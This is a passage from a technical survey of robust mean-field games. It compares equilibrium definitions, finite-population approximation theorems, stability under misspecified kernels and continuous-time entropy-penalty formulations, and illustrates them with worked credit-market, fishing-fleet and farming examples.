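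Liang and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose each finite game has an equilibrium policy, and these policies approach a continuous policy as N grows, uniformly over all states and all distributions that N agents can form. Then the limit is a mean-field equilibrium. The mean-field equilibria therefore include every policy that equilibria of the finite games approach in this way.

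A mean-field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the large finite game, but it need not be close to an exact equilibrium of that game, so the two theorems are not exact converses.

### A condition on nature's worst case

For fixed-path equilibria, Langner and colleagues make two further assumptions. The first is that the mean-field worst-case kernel p\* varies continuously with the population distribution. The second is that, when all agents but one follow π\*, the finite games have worst-case kernels whose marginals (the transition probabilities of individual agents) approach p\* as N grows, uniformly over the remaining agent's policies. Under these assumptions, they prove that for large enough N, π\* is an ε-Nash equilibrium among policies that depend on the date and the agent's own state.

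A coupling argument shows why such a condition is enough. It compares an agent in the finite game, who faces that game's worst-case kernel, with a fictitious agent who moves under p\* along the path μ\*. Both start in the same state and follow the same policy. While their states agree, we can give them the same action and draw their next states so that these differ with probability equal to the total-variation distance between the corresponding rows of the two kernels. If this distance is at most η at each date, the probability that their states have differed at any point up to date t is at most tη.

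Three things contribute to η. First, the finite worst-case row may differ from p\* at the realised distribution, which the assumption rules out for large N. Second, the row of p\* at the realised distribution may differ from the row on the equilibrium path, which continuity controls. Third, the realised distribution differs from μ\* by chance, but this difference averages out at each date. The finite guarantee of any policy π therefore approaches G(μ\*, π, p\*). By the saddle-point property, π\* is the best policy against p\*, so no other policy has a higher limit.

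The credit market passes this test, and Langner and colleagues verify all their conditions for it. The conditions hold because of monotonicity. Other banks' performing portfolios never harm a bank, so nature sets every θ to the lowest value in its interval in the finite game too.

This also explains the inequality that the model needs only for finitely many banks. The assumption covers every deviation, including foolish ones. Suppose a bank pays for risk management only while its portfolio is impaired. Having a performing portfolio now then lowers the bank's chance of having one after the next renewal, and nature might hurt this bank most by letting its loans perform. The inequality requires the reward M for a performing portfolio to exceed anything a bank can lose in this way.

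With the coefficients used earlier, the policy is an exact Nash equilibrium for every N, which is a stronger result than the theorem's. The bottom of the interval is linear in the share of performing portfolios, so random fluctuations in that share don't change the average guarantee, which is exactly 1.30 for any number of banks. Paying for risk management is therefore still better at both dates.

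### The condition asks for more than it needs

The argument needs only an upper bound on what a deviator can guarantee. Nature can always use p\* in the finite game, so a deviation to π guarantees at most roughly G(μ\*, π, p\*), which is no more than the equilibrium value G(μ\*, π\*, p\*). The result therefore depends on whether π\* itself keeps its mean-field value when nature can move the whole population. If it does, a deviation can gain at most an error that vanishes as N grows. If it falls short, a deviation can gain at most the shortfall plus that error.

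In the cautious fleet, the equilibrium is a good approximation even though the assumption fails. Suppose one skipper always tries to cross while the others follow the equilibrium policy. In a large fleet, the worst chance of success for that skipper is 0.80, not 0.50. It sends 54% of the boats to the far ground and leaves the skipper with 3.14, compared with 3.40 at 0.50. The finite worst-case kernel for this deviator therefore doesn't approach p\*, which violates the assumption. But the worst chance for a skipper who follows the equilibrium policy is still 0.50, and the most profitable deviation, staying at the near ground, gains only 1.09/N. For a hundred boats that is 0.011, similar to the 0.008 in the fleet with a known wind.

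In the game that pays ½ − m, the equilibrium at m = 0.2 fails both tests. The finite worst case is p = 0.8 for every N, while p\* is 0.2, and the guarantee falls short by 0.30 in the limit. The equilibrium at m = 0.8 passes both tests because the probability that is worst for a single agent is also the worst when it applies to everyone. Existence conditions cannot distinguish the two, since both are equilibria of the same game.

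### Where the two definitions part

The same test can be applied to the one-period game of Liang and colleagues, in which their definition rejects the fixed-path equilibrium. The game fits the framework of Langner and colleagues if the state includes the date and efforts are restricted to multiples of 0.01. These changes barely affect the fixed-path equilibrium, in which agents in state 1 now choose 0.16 instead of 0.1621.

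In a large finite population where everyone who makes the same choice faces the same transition law, the worst probability of leaving is 0, as under the feedback definition, instead of 0.36. The guarantee tends to 0.076 instead of 0.123, so the assumption fails here too. The assumption therefore excludes the counterexample of Liang and colleagues, which is compatible with the theorem of Langner and colleagues. When the assumption holds and p\* respects any link between similar actions, π\* satisfies both definitions at the given starting distribution.

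Whether an effort of 0.16 is still an approximate equilibrium of the finite game depends on how nature may treat a player who deviates. The table gives the guarantees in a very large population when everyone else chooses 0.16. In all three cases, the best alternative effort is 0.26.

| Nature's powers | Guarantee from 0.16 | Guarantee from 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| One law for each state and action, with no link between actions | 0.076 | 0.066 |
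| One law for all agents, with similar actions linked | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| A separate law for each agent | 0.061 | 0.066 |

In the first row, the policy is an equilibrium even though the assumption fails, because nature can single out anyone who acts differently from the crowd. The link in the second row largely prevents this. In the third row, an agent who conforms is as exposed as one who deviates, so conforming has no advantage. In both the second and third rows, a deviation gains about 0.005, and this gain does not shrink as the population grows.

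### A gap that never closes

Wang built the joining game, where joining earns 1 − κm, to show that stationary equilibria have the same problem. With κ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, each agent counts on a total discounted reward of 10 in the equilibrium where everybody is in state 0 and joins.

In the finite game, nature can send everyone to state 1 at the second date and keep them there. The reward is then 1 at the first date and −1 at every later date, for a discounted total of 1 − 9 = −8. An agent who stays out receives 0, a gain of 8. In general, the gain is (γκ − 1)/(1 − γ) for any κ above 1/γ, which does not depend on N. Requiring nature to use the same law for all agents would not remove the gain, since nature already treats them alike here. By contrast, the stationary equilibrium in which everyone is in state 1 and stays out is an exact equilibrium of the finite game for every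 N.

Wang responds with a stabilising assumption about the joint probability law of a deviator's state, action and next state, together with the population distribution. As N grows, this law under the worst case of the finite game must approach the one in the mean-field game, where the distribution is μ\* and the kernel is p\*. If this holds at every date and for every sequence of deviations, the equilibrium policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium for large N.

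The assumption accurately describes what can go wrong, but it is hard to use as a test because it concerns the worst-case laws of the finite games, which the mean field was introduced to avoid analysing. It also covers all deviations, so it is stronger than necessary in the same way as the assumption of Langner and colleagues.

### How many agents are enough?

Wang also derives explicit error bounds under stronger conditions. A single rule must give the worst row for every state, action and population distribution, and the rows it gives must remain the worst in every finite game, however a player deviates. As in the convergence theorem for the algorithm, ρ + L must be below one, but L now bounds how fast the worst rows change with the distribution.

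Let aₜ be the expected distance between the realised distribution and μ\*, in summed absolute differences. Each date passes on part of the old error and adds new luck:

aₜ₊₁ ≤ (ρ + L)aₜ + √(S/N) + 2/N,

where S is the number of states. The term 2/N allows for the deviator. Because ρ + L is below one, the errors do not build up, and aₜ never exceeds C/√N, with C = (2√S + 2)/(1 − ρ − L). A coupling like the one above then bounds how often the deviator's state differs from that of a fictitious agent in the mean-field game. Adding up the discounted errors gives

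ε ≤ 2(2B + ℓ) · C/√N · ( 1/(1 − γ) + L/(1 − γ)² ),

where B is the largest reward in absolute value and ℓ limits how fast rewards change with the distribution.

The bound is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many agents. In the stationary credit market, S = 2, ρ = 0, L = 0.3, B = 2 and ℓ = 0, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is about 2,207/√N. Rewards lie between −0.02 and 2, so no deviation can gain more than 20.2 in total, and the bound is uninformative for markets with fewer than about 12,000 banks. It guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only with about 49 billion banks or more. The true error is zero for every N, for the same reason as in the two-date market. The theorem establishes a rate, but its constants don't help to judge whether a particular population is large enough.

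An experiment on the ring of states with a goal and crowding penalties gives more direct evidence. Wang fixes the radius, computes the robust equilibrium and measures, for different values of N, how much a player could gain by deviating. The gain shrinks as N grows, at a rate that matches 1/√N.

It is less clear that the theorem explains this result. A player at the goal is worse off when others crowd in. As long as the goal is worth reaching, the mean-field worst case keeps agents away from it. In the finite game, nature could instead hinder one player and help the others reach that player's position. The stabilising assumption therefore probably fails on the ring whenever crowding is penalised. The gain from deviating can still vanish, as it does in the cautious fleet, but the experiment then supports the theorem's conclusion without confirming that assumption.

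### One law or many

In the finite game of Wang, nature picks each agent's transition probabilities separately, after seeing everyone's states and actions. This matters in the game without choices when the payoff in state 1 is m − ½, so that agents there benefit from having others with them. If one law applies to all N agents, a low p reduces the payoff in state 1 but also makes the agent less likely to end up there, and the worst p for the agent approaches 0.25 as N grows. With separate laws, nature avoids this trade-off by sending the agent to state 1 with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2.

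| Payoff in state 1 | Fixed-path values | One law: 100 agents | One law: limit | Separate laws: 100 agents | Separate laws: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m − ½ | 0 | −0.0606 | −0.0625 | −0.2336 | −0.24 |
| ½ − m | 0.06, 0 or −0.24 | −0.2416 | −0.24 | −0.2416 | −0.24 |

When the payoff is ½ − m, the worst outcome is for everyone to end up in state 1, so allowing separate laws does not lower the worst-case payoff.

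Neither limit in the first row equals the fixed-path value of 0, so a fixed-path equilibrium is not in general the limit of either finite game. The feedback definition gives −0.0625, which is the limit with one law.

Separate laws are a questionable model even when each agent has its own unknown. Such unknowns should largely average out across a population, but in this finite game they don't, because nature coordinates them against whichever agent is calculating its guarantee. In the first row, the worst case for each of the hundred agents is to be sent to state 1 while the other ninety-nine mostly stay away, and that cannot happen to all of them at once.

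## How does a robust equilibrium relate to a standard one?

When the ambiguity set contains a single kernel, the fixed-path and feedback definitions both reduce to the standard one, although the feedback definition's policies π(a | s, μ) depend on the population distribution.

The population then follows a single path μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, …, which no agent can alter. Along that path the policy amounts to a schedule

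πₜ(a | s) = π(a | s, μₜ),

which depends only on the date and the agent's own state. A feedback equilibrium therefore gives a standard equilibrium for every starting distribution.

In the two-state game of Liang and colleagues, for example, if agents know that the probability of moving equals their effort, a single equilibrium rule gives a different schedule of efforts for each starting share. The efforts are 0.30, 0.51, 0.76 and so on from a starting share of 0.30, and 0.40, 0.64, 0.87 and so on from 0.40.

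Letting a rule depend on the distribution adds no new outcomes, because one deviator in an infinite population doesn't shift the distribution. In a small group, a deviation could shift it, so people might deter the deviation by threatening to change their behaviour in response. A stationary rule covers slightly less than the standard theory because it must prescribe the same behaviour whenever the same distribution recurs. It therefore cannot describe a population of indifferent agents who stay put for three dates and then move.

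### The worst-case kernel as a known kernel

Even when the ambiguity set is large, every fixed-path equilibrium is a standard equilibrium of another game. Take an equilibrium with path μ\*, policy π\* and worst-case kernel p\*. One half of the saddle-point property says that

G(μ\*, π, p\*) ≤ G(μ\*, π\*, p\*) for every policy π.

This is the standard optimality condition for agents who know that the kernel is p\*. Under the consistency condition of Langner and colleagues, the population already evolves according to π\* and p\*, so this is the standard consistency condition for the same kernel. The pair (π\*, μ\*) is therefore a standard equilibrium under p\*. In the credit market, banks that know θ is at the bottom of its interval also pay for risk management at both dates, and the share of performing portfolios again falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

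The known kernel may have to change from date to date, even if the nominal one does not. In the trading game with a radius of ¼, the worst case for a buyer lowers the chance of success from 93% to 68% at the first date and raises it from 52% to 77% at the second.

In the stationary game, the equivalence needs a small correction, because Wang's definition does not require π\* to be the best policy against p\*. It puts no condition on the rows of p\* that the population never uses, and one of these could be favorable enough that an agent who knew p\* would deviate from π\* to use it. Replacing these rows with worst-case rows, as in Wang's existence proof, turns any robust equilibrium into a standard stationary equilibrium.

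### Why the converse fails

A standard equilibrium under an admissible kernel need not be robust, because a robust equilibrium also requires that kernel to be the worst case at the equilibrium. If banks know that θ is at the midpoint of its interval, the standard equilibrium has a share of 0.4 after the first renewal. Along that path, the worst case for the banks is still the bottom of the interval, so the midpoint kernel fails the requirement.

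The fleet example shows how the extra condition selects among standard equilibria. If the chance of arriving at the far ground is known to be p, the equilibrium share of boats there is 0.5 − 0.08/p. Each admissible p therefore gives one standard equilibrium, and the share rises from 0.34 at p = 0.50 to 0.40 at p = 0.80. In all of these equilibria, fewer than half the boats are at the far ground, so a boat earns more there and the worst case is the lowest chance of arriving. Therefore, only the equilibrium at p = 0.50 meets the extra condition.

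In principle, a modeller could find all fixed-path equilibria by solving a standard game for every admissible kernel and keeping the solutions at which that kernel is worst. This is practical only when one or two numbers describe the kernel. In the credit market, solving a single standard game is enough because the same kernel is worst whatever the banks do.

The selection is also why uniqueness conditions carry over poorly to robust equilibria. In the game without choices whose payoff is ½ − m, the only standard equilibrium for a known probability p is m = p. The three robust equilibria, at 0.2, ½ and 0.8, are each the unique equilibrium of a different standard game, so a theorem about uniqueness under a fixed kernel cannot exclude any of them.

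### Caution or pessimism?

In the cautious fleet, 68% of the skippers try to cross. If the skippers were instead certain that the chance of success was 0.50, the same share would try, and they would also expect to earn 3.40. The number of arrivals would be the same too. If the true chance is 0.65, 44% of the fleet reaches the far ground in either case. An observer of this one game therefore cannot tell whether the skippers are unsure of the chance of success and guarding against the worst case, or certain that the chance is low.

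Other choices can reveal whether a skipper is certain of one probability or considers a range possible. A skipper who is not sailing that day could be offered two bets, one that pays $100 if a particular crossing succeeds and one that pays $100 if it fails. A skipper who is certain that the chance of success is 0.50 values each bet at $50. A skipper who considers every chance from 0.50 to 0.80 possible, and follows the maxmin rule, values the first at $50 and the second at $20. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single probability fits both of these last valuations.

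The difference also matters to anyone who wants to change the skippers' behaviour. If new data narrow the interval to 0.60–0.70, cautious skippers plan for 0.60, and the share who try falls from 68% to 61%. The data would not have this effect on skippers who were already certain of 0.50, because they had no doubt to resolve.

### When no single kernel will do

Under the feedback definition, the reduction to a known kernel can fail. In the earlier fleet example, the boats drift with an unknown current that will leave between 30% and 70% of them at the far ground. A skipper who must anchor the evening before can count on a catch of only 3 at either ground, and choosing between them by coin toss does not help. A few skippers still in harbour, too few to affect the shares, can each either anchor or hire out their boat for 4.

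All the skippers hire out their boats, but no skipper who knew the current would do this. If a share x of the boats goes to the far ground, anchoring at the near ground earns 10x and at the far ground 10(1 − x), so at least one of the two earns 5 or more.

The saddle-point argument fails in the harbour example because the worst-case table of transition probabilities depends on how a skipper deviates. When the population's path is fixed, the worst rows can be combined into one table. In the harbour, however, one table moves the whole fleet, and the table that is worst for a boat at one ground is best for a boat at the other. An observer who sees the skippers hire out their boats can therefore rule out the explanation that they are certain of one pessimistic table.

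In the one-period game of Liang and colleagues, an effort of 0.30 is one of the feedback equilibria, and it is also a standard equilibrium under a single known kernel, though an unusual one. If the probability of leaving state 1 were known to be at its lowest, which is the effort minus 0.20, an agent would prefer an effort of 0.24 when everyone else chose 0.30. The standard equilibrium would then be about 0.25. To support 0.30, the known kernel must make leaving more likely at both higher and lower efforts. For example, the probability of leaving could be 0.10 at an effort of 0.30 and 0.15 at both 0.25 and 0.35. The ambiguity set contains such a kernel, and similar ones for the other equilibrium efforts, each with its lowest probability of leaving at a different effort.

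The reduction does work if one kernel is the worst for every state and every deviation. The two-state game meets this condition because an agent's actions there do not affect how nature can hurt it.

### A shared shock with known odds

In standard games with common noise, agents average over a shared shock whose probabilities they know.

Suppose the chance of a successful crossing is 0.50 on half the days and 0.80 on the other half, the same for every boat, and skippers must decide before they know which kind of day it is. If a share q tries to cross, the expected advantage of crossing over staying is

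E[p(10 − 20qp)] − 1.6 = 4.9 − 8.9q,

so in equilibrium 55% try. If the chance were 0.65 every day, which is the same on average, 58% would try. Fewer skippers try under the shared shock because a crossing is more likely to succeed on the days when the far ground is more crowded. Both figures are well below the 68% of the fixed-path equilibrium, whose skippers plan as if every day were a bad one.

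With common noise, agents in different states still assign the same probabilities to the same possible paths. So adding a shock with known odds also cannot explain why the harbour skippers hire out the boat for 4. Whatever probabilities they assign to the currents, one ground has an expected catch of at least 5, and they should anchor there instead.

### When everyone trusts a slightly wrong model

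Robustness can also refer to how close the equilibrium is to that of the true model when agents trust a slightly wrong transition kernel. These agents do not optimise against a worst case. Aydın and Saldi (2023), in *Robustness and Approximation of Discrete-time Mean-field Games under Discounted Cost Criterion*, study this for stationary equilibria with an infinite horizon. States may form a continuum, and actions come from a closed, bounded and convex set, such as all speeds between two limits.

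The starting point is an algorithm for a single known transition kernel. It keeps an estimate of the population distribution and an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s. Each sweep sets the new Q to the immediate cost plus the discounted lowest Q at the next state, and moves the population forward by one date under the actions with the lowest Q. Wang's algorithm instead solves the agent's whole problem before each move of the population.

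The algorithm converges to a unique fixed point if costs, transitions and best actions all respond gently enough to changes. Let K₁ limit how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the action and the population, and K₂ how fast it changes with the state and the action. Let L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the cost changes with the population and with the state, and let h limit how fast the best action changes. For bounded costs and a discount factor γ, the conditions are

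(1 + h)(K₁ + K₂) < 1,

(hK₁/(1 − γ)) · (L₁ + γL₂K₁/(1 − γK₂)) < 1 − (1 + h)(K₁ + K₂).

The second condition limits a feedback loop in which a change in the population alters costs, which changes the agents' actions, which changes the population again. The loop is stronger when agents are more patient, meaning γ is larger. With h = 0.2, K₁ = 0.1, K₂ = 0.5 and L₁ = L₂ = 1, the right side is 0.28. The left side is 0.23 for γ = 0.9, which meets the condition, and 0.47 for γ = 0.95, which does not.

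A limit on h requires a single best action that changes smoothly. Aydın and Saldi ensure this by assuming that Q is strongly convex in the action, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount. The assumption excludes games like the fleet example, where agents switch between two separate actions. A softmax rule would relax the requirement, but Aydın and Saldi avoid it because it moves the policy away from the true optimum. They warn that this error may become uncontrollable when the model is also wrong.

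Their main theorem concerns a sequence of wrong kernels that approach the true one. If the algorithm converges for each of them and has only one fixed point for the true kernel, then the equilibrium policies and population distributions of the wrong models converge to those of the true model. The proof compares runs of the algorithm that start from the same initial guess under each kernel. After any fixed number of sweeps, the results under the wrong kernels approach those under the true one, and the algorithm's convergence extends this to the equilibria. A modeller can also stop the algorithm before it converges, since enough sweeps on an accurate enough model give a result within any chosen distance of the true equilibrium.

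A more general version drops the algorithm and allows errors in the costs and the discount factor too. It still requires the true game to have a unique equilibrium, with a unique best action in every state.

This kind of stability also connects the two meanings of robustness. A fixed-path equilibrium is a standard equilibrium under p\*, and if the ambiguity set is a small ball, p\* differs only slightly from the nominal kernel. So where standard equilibria are stable, the robust equilibrium must be close to the standard one when ambiguity is small. In the fleet, an interval of 0.65 ± 0.01 raises the share who try to cross only from 58.0% to 58.6%.

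### Replacing a continuum of states with a grid

Aydın and Saldi use their theorem to justify approximating a continuous game by a finite one. For example, if the state is a position along a shore, one can divide the shore into short stretches and choose a point to represent each. Averaging the costs and transition probabilities over each stretch gives a finite game. Each agent then follows the policy that the finite game's solution gives for its stretch's representative point. The finite game is a slightly wrong model of the original, but the error disappears as the stretches shrink. If the original game meets the convergence conditions, the finite equilibria converge to the true equilibrium.

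This application needs a stronger continuity condition, which measures changes in the transition probabilities by total variation instead of Wasserstein distance. A boat that always lands exactly where its skipper aims violates the condition, because the distributions for two different landing points are as far apart as possible in total variation, however close the points are on the shore. The condition therefore requires some randomness in where the boats land.

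The grid also needs its own measure of distance. Two grid points can be very close together while the regions they represent have noticeably different average costs, so the cost may appear to change very steeply between them. Aydın and Saldi avoid this by treating all pairs of distinct grid points as equally far apart.

### When is stability enough?

A modeller who wants to predict the population can use the standard equilibrium if the estimate of the kernel is very good and small errors have small effects. It is hard to know whether the estimate is good enough, because the theorems of Aydın and Saldi are limit results and do not bound the effect of an error of a given size.

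A small estimation error can have a large effect even when the true game has only one equilibrium. Suppose adopting a technology costs 0.49 and the technology works for each adopter with probability p. An agent for whom it works earns an amount equal to the share of the population for whom it works. If everyone adopts, each agent's expected payoff is p² − 0.49. This is positive at an estimate of p = 0.71, so everyone adopting is an equilibrium of the estimated game. If the true value is 0.69, the payoff is negative and the only equilibrium is for nobody to adopt. An error of 0.02 can therefore switch the whole population from not adopting to adopting. Still, an adopter who learned the true value would gain only about 0.014 by opting out, so the wrong equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the true game, even though it is far from the exact one.

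The table compares the fleet's ordinary policy, based on the estimate of 0.65, with its robust policy, based on the interval from 0.50 to 0.80. For each policy, it gives the average reward when everyone follows it and the most that one skipper who knew the true chance could gain by deviating.

| True chance of success | Reward, 58% try | Gain from deviating, 58% try | Reward, 68% try | Gain from deviating, 68% try |
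|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.19 | 0.21 | 3.40 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 3.61 | 0.09 | 3.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.65 | 3.77 | 0 | 3.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 4.05 | 0.59 | 3.87 | 1.57 |

When the true chance is near the estimate, the ordinary policy is almost an equilibrium and the robust one is not. In that case, a skipper who knew the true chance would abandon the robust policy and stay at the near ground. But the robust policy never earns less than 3.40, while the ordinary one can earn as little as 3.19. Part of this advantage comes from more boats spreading out, which benefits the whole fleet but which no single skipper can bring about.

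The ordinary policy would be sensible with thousands of recorded crossings, but an estimate from only 40 could easily be off by ten or fifteen percentage points, so a skipper who cannot risk a bad day has a reason to plan for the worst case. A stability theorem also assumes that agents act on the estimate as if it were true. If they are averse to ambiguity, even a perfect estimate by the modeller does not make the standard equilibrium a good prediction, because the agents will still act on their own, wider set of possibilities.

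## How is the problem posed in continuous time or with a penalty instead of a set?

In the discrete-time theories of 2024 to 2026, nature must choose from a set of kernels. Control theorists had already studied robust mean-field games for more than a decade, mostly in continuous time. In most of their games, nature may choose any law of motion but incurs a penalty that grows with that law's distance from the nominal one.

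### From transition probabilities to drift

In continuous time, the state is usually a diffusion. Over a short time Δ it moves by bΔ, where b is the drift, plus a normal shock with standard deviation σ√Δ, where σ is the volatility. An unknown transition kernel could mean that either number is unknown, but most of these papers treat only the drift as uncertain. This is reasonable because anyone who observes a path closely can work out its volatility. The squares of ever smaller steps add up to σ² per unit of time. Measuring more often doesn't help to estimate the drift, though. If σ = 1, a year of observation always leaves a standard error of 1 in the yearly drift.

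Suppose nature changes the drift from b to b + σh. Over a short step of length Δ, the relative entropy between the distorted and nominal distributions is h²Δ/2, so over the whole horizon it is the expected value of ½∫h² dt. If nature is penalized θ per unit of relative entropy, the total penalty is the expected value of (θ/2)∫h² dt. A large θ discourages distortion, so the agent behaves almost as if the nominal law were certain.

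### Two coupled equations

Let V(t, x) be the value of being in state x at time t, and let μₜ be the population distribution. With one-dimensional states, a robust equilibrium solves

−∂ₜV = max over a, min over h of [ r(x, a, μₜ) + (b(x, a, μₜ) + σh) ∂ₓV + (θ/2)h² ] + (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓV,

∂ₜμ = −∂ₓ[ (b(x, a\*, μ) + σh\*) μ ] + (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓμ,

where a\* and h\* are the optimal choices in the upper equation. That equation, named after Hamilton, Jacobi, Bellman and Isaacs, runs backward from the final reward. The lower one, the Fokker-Planck equation, runs forward from the given μ₀. Each part has a counterpart in the fixed-path definition:

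| Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|
| Backward recursion for the value | Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs equation |
| Minimum over the admissible rows for each state and action | Minimum over h at each time and state |
| Saddle point of policy and worst-case kernel | a\* and h\*, in either order of choice |
| Consistency under the worst-case kernel | Fokker-Planck equation with the drift σh\* |

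If actions do not affect the volatility, a and h appear in separate terms, so the order of choice doesn't matter. The penalty also keeps the problem rectangular, since it applies to each moment separately. A cap on total entropy over the whole horizon would link nature's choices across dates.

Nature's part has an explicit solution. It minimises σh ∂ₓV + (θ/2)h², so

h\* = −σ ∂ₓV/θ,

which leaves the extra term −σ²(∂ₓV)²/(2θ) in the agent's equation. Nature pushes the state towards lower values of V, and pushes harder where V is steeper. If nature instead had a set, |h| ≤ k, it would always push with full force and the extra term would be −kσ|∂ₓV|. The worst drift would then jump whenever ∂ₓV changed sign, like the jumps that trouble the discrete-time algorithms. The penalty removes these jumps.

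It does not guarantee a solution. Tembine, Zhu and Başar (2012), in *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games*, give a simple pair of forward and backward equations that can fail: v′ = m and m′ = −v, with m(0) given and v(T) = −m(T). All solutions are sine waves, and at T = π/4 none of them meets both end conditions unless m(0) = 0. (The paper puts the failure at 3π/4, which is correct if the signs in the two equations are swapped.)

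### A season on the farms

Suppose many farmers each tend one field for a season of length 1. The crop starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the farmer's effort a, plus random shocks with σ = 1. Effort costs a²/2 per unit of time. At harvest the price is 10 − m/2, where m is the average harvest.

A farmer who takes m as given expects the price q = 10 − m/2 for every unit of crop, so ∂ₓV = q throughout the season. The best effort is a = q, and nature's worst-case distortion is −q/θ, which cancels a quarter of that effort when θ = 4.

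Without ambiguity, the average harvest m equals the effort q, so q = 10 − q/2 and both are 6.67. In the robust equilibrium, the worst-case drift also applies to everyone else's field, so the average harvest is 0.75q, which gives q = 7.27 and m = 5.45. As in the cautious fleet, the agents try harder because they assume that the others will do badly.

### Why an entropy penalty looks like risk aversion

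The penalty leads to a formula known from the theory of risk. Take a nominal distribution p̂ over outcomes with values v(s), and write

Z = Σ p̂(s) exp(−v(s)/θ), p\*(s) = p̂(s) exp(−v(s)/θ)/Z.

Taking logarithms in the definition of p\* gives v(s) = −θ log(p\*(s)/p̂(s)) − θ log Z. For any distribution p, therefore,

Σ p(s)v(s) + θ Σ p(s) log(p(s)/p̂(s)) = −θ log Z + θ Σ p(s) log(p(s)/p\*(s)).

The last sum is a relative entropy, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when p = p\*. Nature's best choice is thus p\*, and the minimum is

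−θ log Σ p̂(s) exp(−v(s)/θ).

This formula contains only the nominal distribution. An agent who maximises it is called risk-sensitive, because the exponential gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For large θ, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. In the earlier three-position example, where the entropy ball corresponded to θ ≈ 9.25, the exponential formula gives 5.93, the sum of the worst-case mean of about 5.01 and the penalty of 0.1θ. The mean-variance approximation gives 6.01.

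Under any law, the agent expects at least the penalised value minus θ times that law's entropy relative to the nominal law. This lower bound falls as the law moves away from the nominal one, whereas a minimum over a set gives the same bound for every law in the set.

The derivation also works for whole paths, with the total reward in place of v. Tembine and colleagues prove the corresponding result for diffusions, under smoothness conditions and for a given population path. The risk-sensitive agent and the agent who plays against nature have the same value and the same best policy.

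The equilibria can still differ, as they point out in a remark. The Fokker-Planck equation in the robust game includes nature's drift, whereas the risk-sensitive game has no nature, so its population follows the nominal law. Risk-sensitive farmers with θ = 4 choose an effort of 6.67, as in the standard game, because effort raises the expected harvest without changing its spread. The robust farmers choose 7.27. Both kinds of farmer would act identically given the same price, so the whole difference comes from the law that the other farmers follow.

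### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Many of the continuous-time papers assume that the state moves linearly and that costs are quadratic, which reduces the value equation to an ordinary differential equation. Suppose agents want to keep a state x near zero by choosing an action u, at a cost of x² + u² per unit of time. Nature adds σζ to the drift and pays ρ²ζ². The value, now a cost, has the form zx² plus a term without x, the best action is u = −zx, and z solves the Riccati equation

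z′ + 1 − z²(1 − σ²/ρ²) = 0.

The fraction σ²/ρ² is nature's contribution. Setting it to zero gives the standard game, in which z settles at 1 when the end is far away. With σ = 1 and ρ = 2, z settles at 1.155, so agents push back about 15% harder than in the standard game. But nature's drift opposes them at the rate 0.289x, so the population in the robust equilibrium returns to zero at the rate 0.866, more slowly than in the standard game. In the risk-sensitive game, nature's drift does not act on the population, which returns to zero at the rate 1.155.

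If σ exceeds ρ, the penalty on distortion is so weak that the cost becomes infinite over a long enough horizon. With σ²/ρ² = 2 and no final cost, this happens at a horizon of π/2. In one of Tembine and colleagues' two numerical examples, σ²/ρ² is only 0.0004, so the example is practically a standard game.

Several papers treat games of this kind in which every agent has its own disturbance. Bauso, Tembine and Başar (2016), in *Robust Mean Field Games*, establish the coupled equations for agents whose states have random noise and a disturbance. They apply the equations to producers of an exhaustible resource, and simplify the system by replacing the full distribution with a function of its mean. *On the Solvability of Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games* (2014) defines a robust equilibrium as one where the average state under the worst disturbance equals the average that agents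 took as given. For the risk-sensitive version, it finds a unique equilibrium when the horizon is short and the sensitivity to risk is small. Moon and Başar cover both versions in *Linear Quadratic Risk-Sensitive and Robust Mean Field Games* (2017).

Bauso, Mylvaganam and Astolfi, in *Crowd-averse robust mean-field games*, write out the population's equation in full. Agents in their game are penalized more for acting when the population as a whole is acting strongly, as when many electrical appliances draw power at once. The average disturbance enters the equation for the average state. The paper avoids solving the coupled system exactly by giving each agent a simple internal model of how the average evolves, and the accuracy of the solution depends on how good that model is.

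In these robust games, as under the fixed-path definition, nature chooses the worst disturbance taking the population's path as fixed, although in equilibrium the disturbance does affect that path.

### One disturbance for everyone

Huang and Huang (2017), in *Robust Mean Field Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games with Unknown L^2-Disturbance*, study the other case. Their unknown is a single function of time, f(t), which could stand for a tax or an interest rate. In the one-dimensional case, an agent's state x and the population average m follow

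dx = (Ax + Bu + Gm + f) dt + D dW,

m′ = (A + G)m + Bū + f,

where W is the agent's own random noise and ū is the average action. Because f appears in both lines, nature moves the whole population while it searches for the worst case. It pays f²/γ per unit of time. Huang and Huang do not let f react to an agent's own random shocks, because that would make the agent too pessimistic.

The equilibrium condition requires that when agents assume an average action ū, the actions they choose in response average to ū. They don't have to predict the population's path, which depends on f, so the worst case doesn't have to serve as a forecast. In this respect the game resembles the feedback definition. But ū is a fixed function of time, so other agents do not respond if the population moves unexpectedly. This would suit the banks that learn about each other's loans only months later.

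The farm example shows how much the shared disturbance matters. One unknown weather effect now shifts growth in every field equally, again with θ = 4.

| Game | Effort | Worst shift in growth | Average harvest | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard or risk-sensitive | 6.67 | none in the population | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Robust, population held fixed while nature minimises | 7.27 | −1.82 | 5.45 | 7.27 |
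| Robust, one disturbance for all | 7.00 | −1.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |

Bad weather now raises the price, which partly insures the farmers, so nature distorts less. But the shared weather also makes the fixed-path calculation unreliable. Farmers who choose 7.27 expect a penalised value of 19.8, but a shift of −0.91 in all fields lowers it to 18.6. The high price they assumed requires a worse harvest than nature would choose.

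Nature's problem has a solution only if the penalty outweighs the damage that f can do. In the farm example, the season must be shorter than 4. In a longer one, nature could create an enormous glut and push the price far below zero, at a penalty smaller than the farmers' loss. Huang and Huang express the condition by requiring a Riccati equation to have a solution over the whole horizon. In one of their examples, the state drifts away from zero by itself (A = 0.5, G = 0.25), and the horizon must be shorter than about 2.8. In another, with A = −0.5, disturbances die out and the condition holds for any horizon.

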